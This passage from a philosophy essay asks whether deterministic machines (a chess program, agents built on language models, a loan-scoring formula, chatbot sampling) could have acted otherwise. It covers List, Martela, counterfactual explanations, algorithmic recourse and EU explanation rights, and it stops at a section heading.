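One way to test the claim is to restore the computer to the exact state it was in before move nine and let it run. White will not castle, however often we do this. The other way is to change something small first, such as the next digit from the generator or the time allowed for searching ahead. Suppose we do this a thousand times and White castles in 300 of the runs.

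A program whose author forgot to include castling among its moves would, like White, never castle in an exact replay. It also would not castle in any of the thousand varied runs. An exact replay of any deterministic program gives the same move again, so we learn nothing from it about what the program is good at. This is why Dennett thinks only the varied runs bear on competence.

Dennett calls looking only at identical states the "narrow method". According to Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006), he thinks that anyone who always used it would have to give up most ordinary talk about what things can do. For example, they would have to say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots could not do 25, because with conditions exactly as they are it does 20.

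Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who’s Still Afraid of Determinism?*, a revision of the 2002 paper, put the idea into notation. Let *X* be a set of possible worlds, and let ◇<sub>*X*</sub> *p* mean that *p* is true in at least one of them. The spectator's claim is then:

◇<sub>*X*</sub> (White castles on move nine)

This is the modal analysis again, with *X* in place of condition C. Taylor and Dennett require worlds that are very like ours but not identical, and they accept that "very like" is vague.

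As with Kenny's darts player, one suitable world is not enough for competence. Assessing White's competence requires a count like Jaster's, in this case of how often White castles when castling is the better move.

Real randomness would change little. Information Philosopher correctly objects that a chess computer with access to quantum randomness would not repeat its games after a restart. White might then castle even in an exact replay, but White would play no better than before, and the program without castling code still couldn't castle. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile competence.

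### The incompatibilist's answer

An incompatibilist can accept all these results and reply that they only show what White does in states it was not in. Steward argues that people who fear determinism takes away their freedom want to know what they could have done in the actual situation, not in a slightly different one. Even if a man would have kept his temper had one neuron fired slightly later, it doesn't follow that keeping it was up to him.

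Dennett's larger claim is that determinism does not make everything inevitable. He argued for it using the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a simple deterministic rule sets every cell's next state. Some patterns in the grid avoid harm by deflecting or destroying others that would have damaged them. If a harm is avoided, it was avoidable, so Dennett infers that not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable.

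Steward replies that "inevitable" is ambiguous in the same way as "could". The actual outcome was not inevitable if we consider similar worlds, since other outcomes were possible, but it was inevitable if we consider only identical worlds. The second sense is perfectly good too. Dennett needs to explain why it shouldn't worry anyone, and Steward thinks he doesn't.

He can fairly answer that the narrow sense is useless for chess programs, because the question it raises has the same answer for every program and so doesn't help anyone improve White or bet on it. But people who assign blame want something other than good predictions. The consequence argument was about whether they need the narrow sense, and more chess examples will not settle that.

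Steward has another objection, which doesn't depend on determinism. Looking at what White does in similar worlds tells us what it would or might have done, but saying that it "could have" done something, in the sense of having the ability, is a different claim. Looking at what White *could* have done in those worlds doesn't help either, because we would need further worlds to find that out, and so on without end. A driver who says "I could have turned left" thinks back to the junction and remembers that the road was clear and nobody was holding a gun to her head. Steward concludes that such sentences attribute a power to the driver as she actually was. If the same goes for White, a tester would still want to do the thousand varied runs as evidence of the power, but the power doesn't consist in what happens in them.

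### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, asks for more than Dennett sometimes did. Dennett had argued that an agent can be free without alternatives, and gave the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List therefore has to explain how a deterministic machine could have alternatives. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

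- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three, and a sleepwalker does not.

To find out whether a machine meets these conditions, List uses Dennett's "intentional stance", explaining what a system does by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict in this way. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system is intentional, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He adds that these explanations presuppose alternatives. For example, a political scientist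 who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one.

### How a deterministic machine can have open alternatives

Take a machine with four microstates, each a complete description of everything in it, and this rule:

1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 3, 4 → 4

Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the machine is deterministic. In a coarser description, microstates 1 and 2 both count as macrostate A, 3 counts as B, and 4 counts as C. The machine goes from A to B if it is in microstate 1, and from A to C if it is in microstate 2, so B and C are both possible given only that the machine is in A. When a macrostate describes an agent by its beliefs and goals, List calls what can follow it an agential possibility.

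For White, A might be "castling is legal and White is playing to win", B "White castles", and C "White pushes a pawn". Whether the microstate is 1 or 2 might depend on the next digit from the generator.

Coarse descriptions don't always create openings. If the rule sent microstate 2 to 3 as well, A would always lead to B. But openings are easy to create, because we can group any two microstates that have different successors into a macrostate. A weather map that shows only pressure and temperature may leave tomorrow's rain open, but nobody thinks the weather chooses. So List needs a reason to describe a particular system by its beliefs and goals, and the reason he gives is explanatory.

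Causal control has a test of its own. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

Suppose White has ten possible microstates before move nine, and the generator's next digit determines which one it is in. In microstates 1 to 5, its search prioritizes protecting the king, and it castles. In microstates 6 to 10, its search prioritizes attack, and it pushes a pawn. In the actual game, it was in microstate 7. The priority on attack passes both parts of the test. Being in exactly microstate 7 fails the first part, because White would also have pushed the pawn in microstate 6 or 8. This is why List thinks exact physical states are usually too fine-grained to explain actions.

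Taylor and Dennett look for both sufficiency and necessity in a cause, and think incompatibilists often confuse the two. The computer's state at startup was sufficient for White to lose the twelfth game. It was probably not necessary, since White might have lost from many other starting states, so it is a poor candidate for *the* cause of the loss.

Causal control and alternative possibilities conflict, however. Once White's priority is attack, only the pawn move can follow. Other moves are possible only if we describe White as it was before it had a priority, and then a digit from the generator determines the move, rather than anything White believes or wants. One of List's own examples poses a harder problem. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders something else at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he maintains that he still has a choice. Yet he had the dislike before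 he walked in. If the macrostate includes that dislike, and it always leads to the same order, only that order can follow.

To keep the choice, List could say that an option is open if it is on the menu and he can compare it with the others. That is a reasonable definition, but it is closer to McCarthy's list of available actions than to a macrostate with two possible successors.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

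A sceptic will say that nothing about macrostate A was ever open. The machine is in microstate 1 or microstate 2, and someone who knows which can predict what comes next. Someone who doesn't know is like a person guessing at a coin that has already landed but is still covered. "It could be tails" is true only in the sense that she can't rule it out.

One reply, from List's account of levels, is that what is possible given a macrostate doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Microstates 1 and 2 both belong to A and lead to different outcomes, even after an observer discovers that the machine is in microstate 1. The coarser description can also explain what the finer one leaves unexplained. A complete record of every neuron in a crowd of voters would not explain their vote without a description of their beliefs and preferences. If our best explanations need states like beliefs and preferences,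 and those explanations need alternatives, then we have the same sort of reason to believe in the alternatives as in anything else that a good explanation requires.

This shows that agential possibility is objective, but not that the sceptic was asking about it. The machine was in microstate 1, and it would have had to be in microstate 2 to reach C. List has in effect found another way to choose Dennett's set *X*. Dennett includes every world that is similar enough, while List includes every world where the system has the same beliefs and goals. List's rule is more definite and probably closer to what people want to know when they ask about a choice, but Steward's question about the actual situation applies to both.

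### Why List denies free will to the chess computer

White looks through its legal moves, ranks them with a scoring rule and makes the best one. This meets McCarthy's minimal standard for a simple kind of free will. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) counted IBM's Deep Blue, which had just won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov, as an intentional system with beliefs and desires. He thought these fell just short of the guilty mind that criminal law requires, though he found it hard to see what was missing within the small world of the chessboard.

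List concludes that a chess computer does not have free will. In his view, we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than not doing so. We can instead describe a chess computer as a system whose states are arrangements of pieces and whose rule takes each arrangement to the next. List argues that this explains the play equally well and is by some standards simpler. The same goes for a thermostat. We can say that it "wants" the room to be warmer, or that a temperature reading below the setting switches on the heating.

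List raises a doubt about this in a footnote. If we have to refer to the program's scoring rule to state the rule that takes one arrangement to the next, we have not really eliminated choice. The doubt is serious. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, so nobody can write the rule out as a table. We could follow the program's code instead, but the code lists moves, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. We could also describe the currents in the chips, but then we would no longer be explaining the chess. A thermostat has a short mechanical description that doesn't mention options, and a chess computer has nothing comparable, so List's verdict is much better supported for the thermostat.

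### Does the test settle anything about language models?

A language model is also a fixed function that we can describe completely without mentioning choices. If such a description disqualifies the chess computer, it disqualifies every language model too. List avoids this result by saying that we can ascribe choice to a system, as we do to people, when it is so complex that nobody can feasibly explain it without referring to beliefs and goals.

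Which explanations are feasible depends on our tools as well as on the model. Suppose researchers learned to explain a model's answers by tracing the computations inside it. They would no longer need to explain the answers in terms of beliefs and goals, so the model would apparently lose its free will without any change to its weights. List can reply that the need for such an explanation is only evidence of free will, so the researchers would have discovered that the earlier judgment that the model had free will was wrong.

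In that case, the question is whether the model has stable internal states that work as beliefs and goals, and List's evidence is mixed. A model may give inconsistent answers when users word their prompts differently, which suggests that it has no such states. But he also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that language models had internal representations of place and time that held up when the prompts varied. He also accepts that a model might acquire beliefs in training simply because accurate beliefs about the world help it predict text.

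Whether it helps to describe a model as having goals can also change from one task to the next. When a model completes "The capital of France is", we can explain the answer by how often "Paris" follows such words in its training data, and mentioning a goal adds nothing. When the same model spends an afternoon repairing a program, abandons one fix and goes back to an earlier version, its behavior is hard to describe without mentioning a goal.

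List allows for this. He thinks free will can come in degrees, and that a system may have it only in certain phases, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for a time. He also attributes free will to the whole system rather than to the computer that runs it. So his test might give a fairly stable answer about one system doing one job, but not about language models in general.

### Martela's Minecraft player and drone

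Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist in Finland, goes further than List. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents built on language models and found that both seem to meet all three conditions. The agents were Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

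Agents of this type combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. They set their own goals, break these into plans and adjust their tactics to what happens. In a 2025 abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that the only viable way to explain such behaviour is to suppose that the agents have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

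Voyager suits the difference-making test because it states its current goal in words before acting on it. Someone could replace "make a stone pickaxe" with "find a sheep" and see whether the behaviour changes to match. But a chess computer would pass a similar test, since a different scoring rule would change its moves. Martela's case therefore depends on the claim that no other explanation of Voyager is workable, which was the least stable part of List's test. The drone adds little support because it is fictional and meets whatever conditions its description gives it.

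Martela separates functional free will, which we ascribe to a system when we need to do so to understand and predict its behavior, from physical free will, where intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He claims only the functional kind for these agents. List objects that this makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind, because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents and has no physical version. He also does not claim that any current system has it. Martela's distinction does have the advantage of making clear that the incompatibilist's question remains open.

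Both of them hold that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. List thinks responsibility requires free will and also moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will on his account but largely lack that capacity. The announcement of Martela's paper carried by Neuroscience News adds that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, but this doesn't follow, because Voyager's developers would still be responsible for having built and released it even if it met every condition for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza would deny that responsibility requires free will in List's sense, because they base responsibility on guidance control, which doesn't require alternatives.

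## A loan refused by a scoring model

A bank's scoring model turns an application into a number without comparing options, but people still say that it could have approved a loan it refused. They often mean that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more or paid her bills on time. A counterfactual explanation makes this claim precise by specifying a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

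Suppose a bank approves a loan if

2 × income + 3 × years employed − 4 × missed payments ≥ 10

where income is in tens of thousands of euros. Ruth earns €30,000, has one year in her job and has missed one payment. Her score is 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, so the bank refuses. Here is what happens if we change one figure and leave the others alone:

- With an income of 5.5, the score is 11 + 3 − 4 = 10, and the bank approves.
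- With 2.67 years employed, the score is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10, and the bank approves.
- With no missed payment, the score is 6 + 3 − 0 = 9, and the bank still refuses.

Missed payments have the largest weight in the formula, but Ruth would still be refused the loan if her only missed payment were erased. She would get the loan if she also had an income of 3.5.

### How to compute the explanation

With three features anybody can do this by hand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, showed how to do it for models that nobody could work through. Their explanations state which values led to the score, and which other values would have led to a different score if all the remaining variables had stayed the same. To find those other values, they solve

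min<sub>*x′*</sub> max<sub>*λ*</sub> [ *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) ]

Here *x* is the real applicant, *x′* is an imagined one, *f*(*x′*) is the imagined applicant's score, *y′* is the score we want, and *d* measures how far apart the two applicants are. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes straying from the real applicant. In practice, a program finds the best *x′* for a modest *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The search can use the same software as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data.

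The choice of *d* matters a lot. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results. The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so a change counts as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much.

Say the MAD is 1 for income, 2 for years employed and 1 for missed payments. Changing only Ruth's income gives a distance of 2.5/1 = 2.5, while changing only her years employed gives 1.67/2 = 0.83, the smallest of the options. If *t* is the number of extra years, the program has to minimize *λ*(3*t* − 5)² + *t*/2. The minimum is at *t* = 5/3 − 1/(36*λ), provided *λ* is more than 1/60. The imagined applicant's score is 9.17 when *λ* is 0.1, 9.92 when it is 1 and 9.99 when it is 10. The score approaches 10 but never reaches it, so somebody has to decide when to stop increasing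 *λ*, or aim slightly above the cut-off.

Now suppose that most applicants have spent about the same time in their jobs, so that the MAD for years employed is only 0.5. Changing only that feature now gives a distance of 3.33. The smallest change is to remove the missed payment and raise income to 3.5, which gives a distance of 1.5. Ruth gets a different explanation only because the other applicants are different. The program also needs a constraint that missed payments can't be negative. Otherwise it will recommend −0.25 missed payments, which gives a distance of only 1.25. And if more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for that feature is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

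Wachter and colleagues ran into similar trouble. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then looked for the smallest changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. When they measured changes by squared distance, the results included students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one imagined student had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Using absolute differences, each divided by the variable's median absolute deviation (MAD), gave more sensible results and did not change the grade average. For example, one black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and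 had scored 33.5.

That result is evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race made no difference. For example, no explanation that changes only one feature will mention Ruth's missed payment, although it lowered her score by four points.

The same kind of search can fool an image classifier by finding a change to a picture that is too small for people to notice but gives the picture a different label. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as essentially a counterfactual. They take it as a reminder that an imagined case has to be possible as well as close to the real one.

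### Three claims about one refusal

Suppose the bank tells Ruth that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €55,000. It is easy to hear three different claims in this:

- The model would have approved the loan on other data.
- Ruth could have changed the data.
- The bank could have used another rule.

The bank has established only that the model, using the same formula, would have approved the loan on other data. The dispositional account of ability fits this claim best, if we leave out its requirement about trying. The formula is disposed to give 10 when the income is 5.5, much as a glass is disposed to break when struck. Tests of reasons-responsiveness vary the input in the same way.

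None of this gives the model the power to decide Ruth's own case differently. An applicant with an income of 5.5 is a different case. For the model to approve Ruth's actual application, 6 + 3 − 4 would have to be at least 10. A kitchen scale that reads 300 grams would have read 400 if the bowl had held more flour, but that doesn't mean it could have read 400 for the flour that was there. The chess program White was different because its random-number generator could produce a different digit for the same position on the board. The bank's formula uses only the applicant's data, so its result can't change unless the application does.

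A loan officer with the same file might notice that Ruth missed the payment while she was in hospital, and decide to overlook it. If the officer would have approved the loan had she tried, then by the conditional analysis she was able to, and Ruth can reasonably ask why she didn't. Nothing in the scoring formula corresponds to trying. McCarthy and Hayes's first definition would count the model as able to approve Ruth's loan, but only because that definition leaves the formula out.

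The accounts of ability apply directly to whether Ruth could have changed the data, because she is a person. On Jaster's success view, the answer depends on how often Ruth earns €55,000 in the relevant situations where she intends to. She may have the general ability, because she is competent to do jobs that pay that much, but lack the specific ability because nobody within reach of her home is hiring. The bank's formula contains no information about this. If the bank implies that the refusal was Ruth's own fault, it needs a claim about what she was able to do before she applied, but if it only wants to advise her, it needs one about what she can do now.

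The bank could have used another rule if its managers could have chosen one. With a cut-off of 5, it would have approved Ruth. The conditional analysis works about as well here as for any other human choice. The managers would have set a different cut-off if they had tried, unless a regulator or a shortage of capital prevented them. They also choose the data that the model learns from. People who complain that a model "could have" treated an applicant more fairly often mean that the managers could have chosen differently, so their complaint is about the bank.

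### From explanation to recourse

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, defines recourse as a person's ability to change the decision of a fixed model by changing inputs she can act on, such as income but not age. This ability belongs to the applicant, and the model is part of her circumstances.

Their method starts from a list of what each person can change, in which direction and by how much. It then searches for the easiest listed change that leads to approval, and it can also show when no such change exists. Ruth cannot undo a missed payment. She can increase her years employed only by waiting, so she would have to keep her job for another 20 months to reach 2.67 years. A retired man with a fixed pension of €30,000, no job and a perfect payment record scores 6 and has no recourse. The bank can still truthfully tell him that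 it would have approved him with an income of €50,000.

Ustun and colleagues also used their method to audit credit-scoring models, measuring how many people have recourse and how difficult it is for them. Such an audit can reveal that a model leaves some people with no way of ever getting a loan, a fault that accuracy figures don't show because the model may still predict repayment well.

A list of permitted changes is not enough if changing one feature also changes another. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera give an example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). A bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. According to an ordinary counterfactual explanation, he would have needed either a $25,000 raise, to $100,000, or savings of $30,000. But people in this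 example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of only $10,000 would be enough. It would also add $3,000 to his savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000.

The links between features can also work against the applicant. Suppose Ruth acts on the bank's statement and finds a new job that pays €55,000. Her years in the job go back to zero, so her score is 11 + 0 − 4 = 7, and the bank refuses her again. The bank's statement was true, because it was about an applicant with an income of €55,000 *and one year in the job*. To get the loan, she would need to earn €70,000 or spend a year in the new job before applying.

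Two causal models are involved here, and the bank has only one. It has the exact equation that turns the application form into a score, so it can calculate how changing a number on the form would change the score. To predict the effect of changing jobs, it would need to know how pay, savings and time in a job affect each other in Ruth's life. *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations for those relationships, and proposes looking for actions that will probably work.

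Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats the features as independent. One of their reasons is that people can use the explanations to check their records for mistakes, and it is sensible to treat such mistakes as independent. This seems right to me. If a clerk typed 3 instead of 5.5 for Ruth's income, correcting the entry does not affect her years employed, and the explanation correctly predicts the new decision. Their other reason is that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. That is true, but they also wanted the explanations to help people get a better result next time, and for that purpose it matters that the method leaves out the causal links between features.

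### Hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan describe further problems with counterfactual explanations. They think the same weaknesses affect the main reasons for a refusal, which US credit law has long required lenders to give. In their view, both kinds of explanation are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions are true.

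One assumption is that each change to a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that changes in different features can be compared using the spread of the data. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) relies on this, but the spread of applicants' incomes is a poor measure of how hard it would be for Ruth to earn more. A third assumption is that the features matter only for the loan. If Ruth stays in a job for 20 months to qualify, she may have to turn down a better one.

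The model must also stay the same, but the bank may replace it during the 20 months Ruth waits. An increase in a factor that counts in her favor must never lower her score, which is true of this formula but not of every neural network. And the outcome must be only a yes or no, whereas many lenders also adjust the interest rate.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Recourse methods can rule out changes a person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations and choosing the distance measure to suit the case. A bank could also promise to honour its explanation for two years, even if it changes the model.

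Barocas and colleagues show that remedies can cause new problems. To give advice that suits Ruth's life, the bank has to learn much more about her, which intrudes on the autonomy the advice is meant to respect. The bank also has to choose which true explanations to give her, and may choose the ones that serve its own interests. Giving her more explanations reveals more of the model. For example, anyone can work out from the figures 5.5 and 2.67 that a year of employment counts for one and a half times as much as €10,000 of income.

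These objections don't make it false that the model would have approved an income of 5.5. They show that this is a small part of what an applicant wants to know. How much more she needs depends on her purpose. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that to judge whether a decision was justified, people often don't need to know how the system works inside. We accept that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was sorry, and we don't ask about her neurons. In Zerilli's view, an explanation of a model is often good enough if it has roughly this form and lets people track how the model behaves. A single counterfactual doesn't do much for tracking. Ruth learns about one other point, and would have to guess what happens with an income of 5 and two years in the job. (The score is 12, so the bank approves.)

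### "If you had been white"

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that social categories such as race and gender usually can't be changed one at a time in the way these counterfactuals require. On many accounts, being black in the United States is tied to where a person's family could live, which schools she went to and how people treated her, so it could not have been different while the rest of her life stayed the same. If we imagine her as white, it is not clear what else we should change, or whether we are still imagining the same person. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that using counterfactuals about these categories to explain or assess a model can require an incoherent theory of what the categories are.

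For one law student in Wachter and colleagues' data, their program changed a 1 to a 0 in the race column and raised an exam score. The resulting claim about the network is clear, and anyone with the weights can check it. An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the race column should run this test.

But people will naturally read "if you had been white" as a claim about the student, and the test does not support that reading. It keeps the student's earlier grades fixed, though different schooling might have changed them. It would also miss a network's reliance on race if the network had no race column but used postcodes that reveal race. So I think the objection succeeds against using such sentences to say how a person would have fared, but not against using the test to audit the network. Kasirzadeh and Smart could fairly reply that few people who receive these explanations will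 notice the difference between a claim about the network and a claim about themselves.

### Does the income cause the score?

Taking a new job causes Ruth's years employed to reset to zero. It is less obvious that an income of 3 *causes* part of her score. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that strictly speaking it does not, because a trained model is a mathematical object.

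He has two reasons. First, people define and study a model as a function fitted to data in training, so an explanation of the model should tell us about that function. Second, a model is software, which is distinct from any computer that runs it. If a faulty chip gives Ruth a score of 7, the error is in the chip, and the formula still gives 5. Other philosophers have described the signals between a neural network's layers as causal interactions. Buijsman accepts that there are causal processes in the computer, but denies that they are what we want to explain.

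Buijsman holds that explanations of a model depend on counterfactuals but not on causes. Counterfactuals about mathematics are strange, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. He borrows a solution from Sam Baron and colleagues, who extend the closest-world reading to include impossible worlds. Most claims about Ruth's loan don't need this, because the formula could have been given an income of 5.5. But to suppose that the same formula approved her actual application, we would have to imagine a world where the arithmetic is different. If Buijsman is right, it is mathematically impossible for the model to have decided this same case differently.

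It is difficult to say why the inputs explain the score and not the reverse, because the equation works in both directions. Given a score of 10, one year in the job and one missed payment, the income must be 5.5, but nobody would explain an applicant's income by her score. Some philosophers answer that many inputs lead to the same output, so there is no definite fact about what the input would have been if the output had been different. Buijsman rejects this answer, partly because programs that compute counterfactual explanations find a single closest input for a given output once someone has chosen a distance measure.

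His own answer is that any computer running the model must have the input before it can compute the output, and that changing the output by hand leaves the input as it was. He also finds that a change to a model's input meets the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention, once the word "cause" is removed from them. This would explain why methods designed for causal models also work on trained models.

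Buijsman's answer about direction reintroduces causes, since it relies on what happens first in a physical machine. He accepts this, and thinks other mathematical explanations may get their direction from something else. Someone who thinks of the bank's computer and says that the income causes the score will make the same predictions about every application. But where the mathematics stops does matter in practice. It covers everything from the application form to the score, but how Ruth came to have those figures and what she can do about them are causal questions on anyone's view.

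### What EU law requires

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding introductory text.

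The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the court that had to enforce the order asked the Court of Justice what that meant in practice.

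The Court held that the GDPR's right of access includes a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. However complex the system is, the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible.

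For credit profiles like this one, the Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make such an explanation compulsory, and it did not say that one example would always be enough or that the person must be able to bring about the differences. So a bank might satisfy this part of the judgment by telling the retired man that he needed an income of €50,000. But the judgment connects the explanation to the right to contest a decision, and an applicant can do that better if she knows which data counted against her.

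The Court also ruled that if a firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

A bank can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying its scores from somebody else. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, says the Court treated an agency's score as an automated decision in its own right when the lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to make a contract.

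Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people who suffer certain harmful effects from a decision that an organization based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. They can ask the organization to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that the high-risk systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except for detecting fraud.

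According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an EU amendment to the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, just before most of the Act began to apply on 2 August. The amendment postponed the main rules for systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify these systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

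The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, exempts high-risk systems already in use before the AI Act's postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a private bank keeps its old scoring formula, Ruth may never have a right to an explanation under the AI Act, though she already has one under the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated.

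## A chatbot's answer, generated again

The bank's formula gives Ruth the same score every time, but a chatbot can usually give different answers to the same question. Suppose a user asks "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% and "no" a probability of 70%. If it answers "yes", she can have it run again, and this time it may say "no". The second run shows that the model can say "no" from the same starting point, but that may not prove it could have said "no" the first time.

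### What the second run changes

The second answer did not have quite the same starting point as the first. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a run is sure to repeat only if the random numbers and the details of the arithmetic also stay the same. Asking for another answer keeps the weights and the prompt but uses new random numbers, so it resembles the varied runs of the chess program White rather than the exact replay.

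We also learn very little from the fact that another answer was possible, and much more from how probable it was. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of 20 tokens, and plain sampling gives every one of them a probability above zero. In this sense the model could have answered the question about hot dogs with any 20 tokens. Operators often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which reduces the number of possible answers but still leaves a great many.

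When a model works as an agent, a small difference between runs can grow. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-support agent given the same message might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Fixing the random numbers wouldn't always prevent this, because a web page or database may have changed between runs.

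### Different answers at temperature zero

If the operator sets the temperature to zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so every run should give the same answer. Many services still give different answers, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens.

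The differences start with rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference like this can change which one comes out ahead, and the model then continues from a different text.

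The order of the additions changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. Given everybody's requests, the server is deterministic, but a single user can't see the other requests, so to her the answers vary for no apparent reason. A common explanation was that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in a different sequence each time. This is incomplete, because Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time.

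The numerical differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied on problems from a mathematics competition. For four small models using a common number format, the standard deviation averaged between 0.003 and 0.006, and a format that keeps more digits made the variation several times smaller. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, variation this small would not change a "no" that had a probability of 70%, but a long answer contains many tokens, and a near-tie at any one of them can change the answer.

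Engineers can remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that produces identical outputs regardless of the batch, though with some drawbacks. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that frameworks for running models have begun to include it.

If a model answers "no" because more people were using the server at that moment, its answer is even less like a choice than a random draw is. In that case, whether the *model* could have answered "no" depends on what we count as the model. The service as a whole could have, given different traffic, but the mathematical function could not, because without rounding it has only one top token for this question.

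### Replaying the universe

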